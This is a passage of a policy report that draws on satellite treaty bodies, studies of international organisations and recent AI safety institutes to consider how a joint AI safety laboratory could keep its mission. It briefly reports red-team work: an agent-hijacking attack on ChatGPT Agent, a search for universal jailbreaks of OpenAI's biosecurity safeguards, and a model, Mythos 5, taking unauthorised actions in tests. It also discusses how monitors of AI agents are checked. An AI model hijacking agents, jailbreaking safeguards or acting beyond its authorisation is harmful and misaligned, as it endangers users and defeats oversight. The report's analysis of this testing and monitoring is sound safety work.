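MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that Intelsat is still a useful model, and that these differences make it a better one in some respects. They take no position on whether governments should build AGI together.

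Another difference matters more for safety. A faulty satellite cost its owners money, but Intelsat's members never had to decide whether a working satellite was too dangerous to switch on. They wanted to cover the world quickly, and they succeeded. The members of an AI project might have to leave an expensive and apparently working model unused for years, and Intelsat's early history provides no evidence about whether they would. The report also concentrates on the years before 1973, so it covers little of what happened to Intelsat's public duties once a private company owned the satellites.

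### ITSO's dispute with the company it supervised

The treaty organisation continued after 2001 as the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which now has 149 member states. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the company's three public duties, which are to maintain global coverage and connections, serve "lifeline" customers who depend on the system, and give everyone access without discrimination. The company accepted these duties in a Public Services Agreement, in return for the satellites and the right to use orbital positions and radio frequencies that the members had secured together. The United States and the United Kingdom license those positions to the company.

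Conny Kullman, the last head of the old Intelsat and the first chief executive of the new company, signed the agreement for both sides. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) uses this to argue that governments had dictated the terms, and that the agreement was therefore not an ordinary business contract. His signing for both sides also means that the officials who would have to enforce the agreement had not negotiated it.

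The agreement's main weakness was how it paid for supervision. Money set aside at privatisation covered ITSO's costs for the first twelve years. After that, Intelsat had to fund ITSO, but the two sides had to negotiate the amount in good faith. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026) records that annual funding rose from $1.3 million in 2001 to about $1.8 million in 2019. In July of that year, Intelsat cut it drastically without ITSO's consent.

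ITSO took Intelsat to arbitration over the money and missing information about the company's performance. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in 2020, which suspended the case before the arbitrator could rule. By then ITSO had spent its entire fund for disputes, about $620,000. Some member states gave ITSO roughly $111,000 to stay open, and it had not repaid them by February 2026.

Bankruptcy could also have ended the public duties. American law lets a bankrupt company reject an "executory" contract, under which both sides still have obligations to each other. ITSO maintains that its agreement with Intelsat is not executory, because ITSO owes the company nothing and the duties come from a treaty. ITSO's members had also prepared for trouble by amending the treaty. Under the amendment, which took effect in 2017, other operators could use the shared frequencies if Intelsat went bankrupt, gave them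 up or misused them, provided that those operators accepted the same duties. But a replacement operator would have needed suitable satellites and licences from the American or British government. Intelsat instead reorganised its debts and kept operating.

By 2025 Intelsat was supplying so little information that ITSO was "unable to assess" whether the company had fully met its obligations. The special contract that protected lifeline customers had also ended. Countries may have kept their connections, but ITSO could not check. This is ITSO's side of the dispute, and Intelsat could reasonably have replied that supervision was less valuable now that other operators offered global coverage. Even so, a company should not be able to decide how much supervision it needs by cutting its supervisor's budget.

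SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat in July 2025 and automatically inherited the agreement. The US Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its licence conditions still applied. In December SES agreed to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year through fiscal year 2028, less than 0.05% of the revenue SES expected in 2025. The deal does not replace the fund for disputes, so ITSO would still struggle to pay for another arbitration.

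ITSO now hopes for a more cooperative relationship with the company. Its previous head suggested adding financial penalties if the company failed to meet its public duties. His successor recommends waiting before proposing any changes, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* (2026). The company would have to consent to any changes. Cooperation has already brought ITSO more money. But in the 2025 paper on its future, ITSO said it could be "a major asset for the operator", even though its job is to supervise the operator. An organisation whose budget depends on a company's goodwill can easily drift from checking the company to helping it.

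A permanent endowment would have prevented much of this. At a 3% return after inflation, $60 million would produce $1.8 million a year, which was ITSO's highest annual funding. The $60 million is about 2% of the $3.1 billion that SES agreed to pay for Intelsat. Governments that sell any part of a joint AI laboratory should set aside enough money for its supervisor before the sale, including for lawsuits, and put the public duties into licences that a regulator can withdraw.

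### Inmarsat and distress calls at sea

Governments founded Inmarsat in 1979 to provide satellite communications for ships, and privatised it in April 1999. The Global Maritime Distress and Safety System had come fully into force ten weeks earlier. Its rules require larger ships on international voyages to carry approved equipment for calling for help and receiving warnings. Inmarsat was then the only company approved to provide two-way satellite communications for the system. Its new owners might have preferred to use the satellites for more profitable customers, so the governments needed a way to protect the distress service.

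The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) became the supervisor and signed a public services agreement with the company. It also received a special share, with which it could veto changes to the company's constitution that would undermine the distress service. A contract gives the supervisor a claim if the company stops providing the service, while a veto can stop the owners from reorganising the company so that it can no longer do so. OpenAI's non-profit foundation similarly kept special voting rights when the company restructured in 2025. IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), the current contract with Inmarsat, has separate articles on compliance, disputes, IMSO's costs, transfer of the agreement and voluntary winding-up.

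Inmarsat reports on the performance of its distress service to IMSO, which reports to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. The agency expects the service to be available at least 99.9% of the time, which allows about 8.8 hours of failure a year. Customers also notice failures quickly. When a power fault interrupted an Inmarsat satellite over the Asia-Pacific region in April 2023, farmers in Australia found that their tractors' guidance systems had stopped working.

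Inmarsat has changed hands several times since 1999, and the American company Viasat bought it in 2023. The distress service has continued under every owner. In September 2025 Inmarsat signed a new agreement with IMSO, and Viasat's chief executive then joined a visit to the UN shipping agency (IMSO, *Viasat+Inmarsat reaffirms commitment to GMDSS*, 2025).

Inmarsat no longer has a monopoly. The UN agency approved the American satellite company Iridium in 2018, and later China's BeiDou system. IMSO also supervises them, and its *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026) is a standard contract for any provider. IMSO has also had to change its funding so that several companies share the cost. These changes strengthened supervision, because IMSO no longer depends on one company for its income. The threat to withdraw a provider's approval is also more believable when ships can use another provider.

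| | Intelsat, supervised by ITSO | Inmarsat, supervised by IMSO |
|---|---|---|
| Main public duty | Global coverage, lifeline customers and equal access | Distress and safety communications at sea |
| How the supervisor detects a failure | Mostly from information the company provides | From availability figures, and because users notice |
| What the company could lose | Its licences, if the American or British regulator acted | Its approval to provide the distress service |
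| How the company pays the supervisor | In instalments, after negotiations | In full at the start of each year |
| Other companies under supervision | None so far | Iridium and BeiDou |

The two cases differ in too many ways to show which protection mattered most. Inmarsat also had a commercial reason to maintain its distress service, because shipowners had to buy approved equipment and often used it for ordinary communications too. Supervision is much easier when a company gains customers by meeting the standard.

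### Which AI safety duties are as easy to check

Some duties of an AI company would resemble those of a distress service because an inspector could test them often and get a clear answer. A company might have to give outside evaluators access to a model within two days of a request, staff a telephone line for urgent safety reports at all hours, or be able to shut down a model on every computer within ten minutes. An inspector could make unannounced requests, run drills, and time the company's response.

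Inspectors could also measure part of a monitoring system's performance. Suppose a company has to monitor all its AI agents for forbidden actions. Inspectors secretly add 1,000 examples of such actions to the agents' records, and the monitor catches 990. Its detection rate for actions of this kind is about 99%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. But a capable model might misbehave in a way the inspectors hadn't thought of, and the test wouldn't measure how reliably the monitor catches that.

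Checking other seemingly measurable duties depends on what the company reveals, as it did with Intelsat's duty of equal access. For example, an inspector cannot tell whether a company reported an incident on time without knowing that the incident happened. Security is also hard to check, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. Inspectors can stage attacks to test the defences, but a year without a known theft is weak evidence that none occurred.

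The duty to avoid a catastrophe is the hardest to supervise by looking at results. If a company's models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the risk is 5% a year, the chance is still 60%. Ten safe years are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. By contrast, a distress service that works 99% of the time is out of action for about 88 hours a year, ten times the permitted amount, and its supervisor would know it was over the limit well before the end of the year.

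Governments could therefore privatise a monitoring service or an emergency shutdown service and supervise it much as IMSO supervises Inmarsat. They should not sell the right to decide whether a more dangerous model is ready for training or release. A supervisor could discover a bad decision only after it had caused harm, so governments would need to examine the evidence and consent beforehand. A special share could protect that arrangement after a sale if it let governments veto any change to the release rule and any transfer of the models to another owner.

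## What studies of many international organisations and treaties show

Advocates of a joint AI project often cite Intelsat or CERN, while sceptics cite the Baruch Plan. People choose such famous cases knowing how they ended, so a few of them cannot show how often international bodies of this kind fail. Political scientists have tried to measure this by collecting data on hundreds of organisations and treaties, most of them obscure.

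### How often organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23. The sample included only organisations with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. Many scholars had previously assumed that international organisations almost never close.

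The 39% figure mixes organisations of very different ages, so the early deaths are more useful to a founder. Of the 561 organisations in the sample, all founded at least ten years before the data end, 47 (about 8%) died within ten years of their founding. About 111 (about 20%) died within twenty years, which slightly understates the risk because the youngest organisations had not yet had twenty years.

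An organisation's work sometimes continued after the organisation ended. Successors replaced 61 of the defunct organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined a different one. Members dissolved 58, let 48 become inactive, and let four expire with their treaties. These last three groups, about a fifth of all the organisations studied, had no formal successor.

International organisations ended in clusters, with 29% of existing ones ending in the 1940s and 18% in the 1990s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. After adjustment for membership, region and breadth of purpose, technical and scientific organisations ended without a successor at a little under half the rate of economic ones, and security organisations did so at about 1.8 times the rate of economic ones.

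A joint safety laboratory would belong to both groups. The technical bodies that have lasted longest, such as the Universal Postal Union, do useful work that matters little to the balance of power. A closer parallel may be the conference that European countries set up in 1882 to standardise their railways. Its subject was also technical, but armies moved by rail. Franco-German rivalry deadlocked the conference after 1914, and it dissolved in 1938.

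Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organisations with more members died less often. However, she counted members at the end of each organisation's life, so some may have been small because countries were already leaving. In simple comparisons, organisations open to every country survived more often, but in her full statistical model restricted membership was associated with a lower death rate. Founders who want to start with a small group therefore need not expect that choice to shorten the laboratory's life.

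An organisation's size and the departure of its members also affect its survival. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, with 21 major deaths since 1815. A laboratory that cost tens of billions of euros would presumably count as major. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that the exit of a region's dominant country can prompt reform and make the organisation more resilient. That is only mildly reassuring for a laboratory that relied on American chips and models, which would lose much more than a membership fee if the United States left.

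### Organisations that stay open and achieve little

An organisation can stay open but do almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations meant to promote free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as dead in any year when a standard yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive. She used a gravity model to separate living organisations from what she calls zombies. The model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. She classed an active organisation as a zombie in any year when its members traded less than the model predicted.

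The organisation was alive in about 52% of the observations, a zombie in 38% and dead in 10%. Each observation covers one organisation in one year, so the same organisation can appear in all three groups. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, was a zombie in 1994 and alive again in 2013.

The measure is crude because members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation. A gravity model's errors also average roughly zero across all pairs of countries, so some groups will trade less than it predicts even if their organisations work well. The 38% figure is therefore better evidence that inactivity is common than of its exact rate.

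Gray expected good staff and independence to keep an organisation alive. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for living in a difficult city. She rated independence by what an organisation's own institutions do in practice, from nothing to making the main decisions. Organisations in attractive cities were more likely to be alive, as were those with more independence. When she compared each condition with the other two, a difficult city was associated mainly with zombie years and low independence mainly with dead ones.

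Gray uses the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM to argue against the possibility that governments put organisations in unattractive cities because they expected little from them. CARICOM has its headquarters in Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the members chose it. The secretariat had trouble filling senior posts only later, as conditions in the capital got worse. Gray's result on independence is harder to interpret, because governments may give more freedom to staff who are already doing well.

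A laboratory in Geneva or London would have no trouble with its location, but AI companies would compete for its researchers. That competition makes the European plan's average of €500,000 a year for each employee look less extravagant. Independence has benefits, but it also frees staff to change the mission.

### Surviving by changing purpose

Gray's *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) adds a fourth condition, change, and illustrates it with two organisations that outlasted their original purposes. Governments created the World Bank to finance reconstruction after the Second World War, but the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, largely took over that work. The Bank became a development institution in the 1960s. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. After the money ran out, its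 members kept meeting without achieving much, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which collects economic data and reviews national policies.

Both reasonably count as successes, because the original work was finished or others were doing it. A safety laboratory that switched to building commercial models while nobody could reliably control them would have a very similar record of more meetings, more output and a growing budget. Survival statistics would not distinguish it from a laboratory that had kept its promise to work on safety.

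Gray's earlier measure comes closer to testing whether organisations stay loyal to their mission, because it compares each one with its original goal. West African states founded ECOWAS for economic integration. It achieved little for trade, but from 1990 it became an effective peacekeeper. Judged by trade, an organisation like this can look like a zombie, while a study of deaths counts it as a survivor. No one has yet measured, across a large sample, how often international bodies abandon an unfinished mission for a more profitable one.

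### Which treaties have measurable effects

A treaty can also stay in force without changing what governments do. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues reviewed 224 statistical evaluations of treaties in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier, the core sample was the 82 studies that had enough detail to combine, which covered 53 treaties.

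Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that outside trade and finance, enforcement such as fines or expulsion was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with success. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries seemed to do better, and effects looked larger soon after signing than after ratification, which may mean that the negotiations themselves change behaviour.

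The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons by policy area and by enforcement, so it is less likely that they picked out those results because they looked striking. The studies measured very different things, from child labour to trade, so the team converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.2 points, would score 5, while one that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, would score 2. The review is therefore better at showing whether researchers have detected effects than how large the effects are. Poirier and Hoffman also accept that some treaties may look useless because nobody has studied them well enough.

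Most designs for a joint laboratory rely on audits and published reports, but this review offers no evidence that these measures work by themselves. The comparison with treaties is imperfect because an auditor inside a laboratory could see far more than a treaty committee reading governments' own reports. Even so, it would be sensible for a failed audit to have a consequence, such as automatic suspension of the project.

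### Strong rules and easy problems

Enforcement clauses may be correlated with success without causing it. According to one line of research that Gray cites, governments mostly join organisations whose rules require what they would have done anyway. If so, they will most readily accept strict penalties for breaking rules they already expect to follow.

Suppose there are 100 treaties, half on easy problems and half on hard ones. Easy treaties succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 20%, and enforcement makes no difference to either. Governments put enforcement clauses in 40 of the easy treaties and 10 of the hard ones.

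| | Easy treaties | Hard treaties | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With enforcement | 40 | 10 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 68% |
| Without enforcement | 10 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 32% |

Enforcement seems to double the success rate even though it has no effect. A researcher could correct for this by comparing easy treaties only with other easy ones, but difficulty is hard to measure. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, describes one approach, in which a problem is "benign" when governments want the same thing and becomes more "malign" as their interests diverge. Some researchers think protecting the ozone layer was a benign problem for the European Community. Salt pollution in a shared river is more malign, because the country upstream would pay for a clean-up that helps the country downstream.

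The bias can also make monitoring look less effective than it is. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) examines a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations and argues that governments fit the rules to the problem. International organisations help monitor 63% of the disarmament agreements in the sample, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. If governments add monitoring where they most fear cheating, monitored treaties will include many of the hardest cases. Monitoring could then look useless even if it helped, much as hospitals can look dangerous because their patients are ill. This is one reason to be cautious about the review's finding on oversight.

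Written clauses can also mislead about how a treaty is enforced. Koremenos (2011) points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no punishments, while the international coffee agreements of the 1960s set them out in great detail, though governments presumably cared no more about coffee. She argues that governments sometimes leave punishments out on purpose and rely on informal means, which a study of treaty texts will miss.

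Strict rules may still be useful. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply to an earlier study of selection, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued that a treaty can attract governments that already intend to comply and also hold them to it when they are later tempted to stop. A laboratory's founders would want both effects. The rule on publishing harmless research would probably be easy to keep, because every member gains from it, while the rule against selling a profitable but untested model would be much harder. Compliance with the first rule would therefore be weak evidence that members would comply with the second.

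Research on treaty design makes strict terms look more practical. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) found that monitoring does not appear to deter countries from joining environmental agreements, and that offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes encourage them to join. Koremenos found that the typical agreement has an end date and lets members withdraw. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she disputes that a longer agreement shows a more serious commitment. Founders could therefore give a laboratory a fixed term, and make renewal depend on an audit of its mission, without signalling a lack of commitment. This would be unusual, since most organisations have no end date.

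### The odds a founder should start from

A founder with no special information should put the chance of the laboratory closing at about 8% within ten years and 20% within twenty. Anyone who is 90% confident that it will still be doing safety research after twenty years needs a reason to expect better than the roughly 80% chance that it will even be open.

A new laboratory has to be productive as well as survive. Of the organisations in Gray's data that still existed, 58% (52/90) were "alive", meaning that they were making progress on their original goals. Multiplying this by an 80% chance of surviving for twenty years suggests a 46% chance that a new laboratory will be open and productive in this sense after that time. This is only a rough starting point, because the two figures come from different samples and trade organisations are a poor guide to research ones.

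Technical work, rich members and an attractive location are reasons to raise that estimate, while military rivalry and the commercial value of the results are reasons to lower it. Hardly any organisation in these studies had to resist commercial pressure of this kind. The reasons to lower the estimate deserve more weight, because a laboratory that gave in to military or commercial pressure could go on operating for decades with a different purpose.

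Founders could improve on these odds by noticing trouble early. In a 2026 brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation with its own past record, using measures that suit its work. For a laboratory, these might be the share of computing time spent on safety research and the number of its methods that outside developers have adopted. If the governments wrote the measures into the charter before the first licence was sold, managers could not later choose measures that made a change of purpose look like success.

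## How public AI institutes and AI companies have kept or changed their safety mandates

Since 2023, AI safety institutes and AI companies have faced a kind of commercial pressure that was rare in the statistical studies. Each institute belongs to one government or to the European Union, and mostly tests companies' models.

### Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security"

The British government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models and research their risks. Its founding plan covered harm to society as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks,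 fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". But under the same announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave a better defence of the name when he said that staff had concentrated on security from the start.

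Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that the government had promised to tackle social harms through its AI institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone would now do so. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the defence partnership, arguing that weaknesses in frontier models could themselves threaten national security. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee. He had not needed Parliament's consent, because the government's AI institute is part of his department and no law defines its purpose.

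The change did little damage to AI control research. Within six months the institute had launched an international fund for it, and in November 2026 its directors were still warning the prime minister about AI control. When the institute narrowed its mission, it gave up one subject but kept the one that matters most to a joint safety laboratory. A charter that said only "AI safety" would also have allowed it to drop control research and keep the other subject.

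### The American institute's two new names

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

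The centre kept some of its earlier duties, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. But Lutnick also told it to assess the state of international AI competition, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure American dominance of international standards. Lutnick openly ordered this shift towards national advantage, so stricter supervision of the staff would not have prevented it.

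MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* nevertheless saw the institute's core mission as continuing, and the evidence on testing supports this. A government taskforce on AI and national security began with experts from bodies including the Defense and Energy departments and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. That month the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

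By October 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as Lutnick did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Much else had changed, however. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In October, news emerged of a plan to move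 three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science policy and cyber directors. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the technology news site The Information.

The US centre for AI safety has stopped publishing some of its research. The halt seems to apply mainly to reports on leading American models, which are the findings that other governments and the public most need. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reported more broadly that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But after the reported order to stop, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. NIST is also asking for comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", which is how much AI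 improves people's ability to do a task.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, but that money could disappear when the president's priorities change. The episode also shows the limits of relying on a written mission, since comparing the official duties would have revealed the drift in 2025 but not what happened in 2026. The number of public reports and the months without a permanent director would have been better warning signs.

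### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wanted to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The official reason was that measurement had to keep pace with the technology. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* emphasises that public trust helps people adopt AI, which can bring new products and jobs. Measuring risks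 can help adoption, but a body whose main purpose became adoption would be under pressure to reassure people.

The network's technical work has continued so far. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul and the network's first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing tests that fit the question, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping good records. These are basics, but an international laboratory could not enforce a release rule if its members measured the same model in incompatible ways.

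Members have also begun to work out what evaluators should publish. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks. This is a sensible division for dual-use findings, but someone still has to decide which details are dangerous.

All ten of the network's founders, including the United States, were still listed as members in 2026. The neutral name may have helped to keep the American government involved after it removed "safety" from its own institute's name. If so, the network gave up little, because it lets members share methods but cannot require a test, examine a model without a company's permission or stop a release. A joint laboratory with those powers would risk much more by making a similar concession.

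### What the institutes have found, and what they depend on

The two leading institutes have found flaws in AI products. In July 2025 the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the centre's staff at first thought an attacker could not use. The staff then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, which worked about half the time. This could let an attacker control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre had early access to the product but found the flaws by testing the released version, so users were exposed to them for a while.

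The British institute started earlier, in May 2025, when it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

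The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across many forbidden requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports and tried again after OpenAI fixed the problems. By the end they needed sophisticated methods to break through, and their attempts set off many warnings that would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. This account comes from OpenAI, which wants credit for cooperating, but OpenAI says the institute agreed that the safeguards had become much stronger.

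Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes access at several stages of development. Early access is useful because a company can change its safeguards more easily before customers start using a model. But all this access was voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) and *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported the decision.

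A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the previous model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions during its tests. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. The company had paused some outside hacking tests after finding failures in its model's behaviour and in security controls. It had also limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, although a similar limit had not stopped the institute from testing Mythos 5. Even if Anthropic had a good reason, an evaluator that can lose access at any time has an incentive to avoid embarrassing a company.

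Later that month, the obstacle to British testing was the American government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials wanted to examine new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British did, because the companies were American. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had now declined to submit a new model twice in a month. The White House had changed its mind by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A joint laboratory's right of access would therefore have to bind both the companies and their home governments.

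Budgets are another weakness. Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, about an eighth of what the British institute gets in a year. That would pay for fewer than 20 people at the European laboratory plan's average of €500,000 per employee. In June a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not stop a later government from ignoring the centre's findings.

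### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which the British institute launched in July 2025, is the closest thing to a pooled international programme of AI control research. It began with £15 million and had more than £27 million by February 2026. Its public partners include Canada's AI safety institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Its private partners include the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon also contributes computing time, which most university researchers could not afford.

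The project gives researchers grants, mostly between £50,000 and £1 million. Outside experts help the institute assess applications. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, on subjects ranging from the mathematics of supervising a more capable system to methods for detecting deception.

OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. It said its money would pay for more of the projects the institute had already assessed and would not influence which ones were chosen. This is a good arrangement because it makes it harder for OpenAI to steer research towards its own products. But the institute also tests OpenAI's models, and a fifth of a budget is enough to make a public body careful about offending a donor. Companies could reduce this problem by committing their money several years in advance.

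Ownership of results matters less for the Alignment Project than it would for a central laboratory. British research councils normally let the university that does the work keep the intellectual property. If the project's grants follow that practice, a university could license a useful monitoring method exclusively to one company. A grant condition could prevent this by requiring the university to offer any safety method to all developers on equal terms. Dual-use results would need a separate review, because academics usually decide for themselves when to publish.

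The project shows that governments, charities and competing companies will pay into one fund for AI control research, though the fund is only about a thousandth of the estimated cost of the European laboratory. It avoids the hardest questions about joint control because a British public body runs it. Its international partners can stop contributing, but they cannot outvote a minister who wants to change its purpose. The project also has no frontier model to release.

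### What became of Europe's "CERN for AI"

In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council in her programme for a second term as Commission president. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she applied the CERN comparison to a different plan, to raise €200 billion in public and private investment. Of this, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training models.

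The research part began in November 2025 as a €107 million pilot called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE connects existing researchers, data and computers instead of gathering them in one laboratory. Half of its programme supports research on AI itself, including safe frontier systems, and the other half helps scientists use AI in fields such as medicine and climate research. Its budget is about 0.3% of the €31.5 billion in the Centre for Future Generations' estimate.

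It is too early to say that this programme has drifted, since the Commission never promised a laboratory devoted to safety. But the political idea had changed by the time it was funded. Most of the money went to computing capacity, which companies and national governments wanted, and safety is not the purpose of the planned European Future AI Lab either. Safety research has no comparable group of customers asking for it, so it will need a protected share of these budgets.

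### China's cooperation organisation

On 26 July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. President Xi Jinping also promoted the idea at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

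The plan combines technical cooperation, wider access to AI and common rules. It might attract countries that the American-led proposals leave out, and China's participation would remove a major rival from the race that worries MacAskill's critics. But an organisation with such a broad purpose could distribute Chinese models, do almost no safety research and still fulfil its mission. A joint safety laboratory could cooperate with it on testing, but should not depend on it for control research unless its members agreed on a separate budget and purpose for that work.

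### OpenAI's non-profit control

Companies have tried stronger mission locks than governments have given their institutes. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board controlled the company and investors' profits were capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. If a $10 million stake had grown to $10 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the non-profit the other $9 billion.

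OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review later found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal, so the episode did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous model. It did show that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if the staff can leave together and a rival is ready to employ them.

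The lock also failed to protect safety research inside the company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It broke up the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The European plan's 25% minimum for foundational research could fail in the same way unless someone outside management checked how the computers were used.

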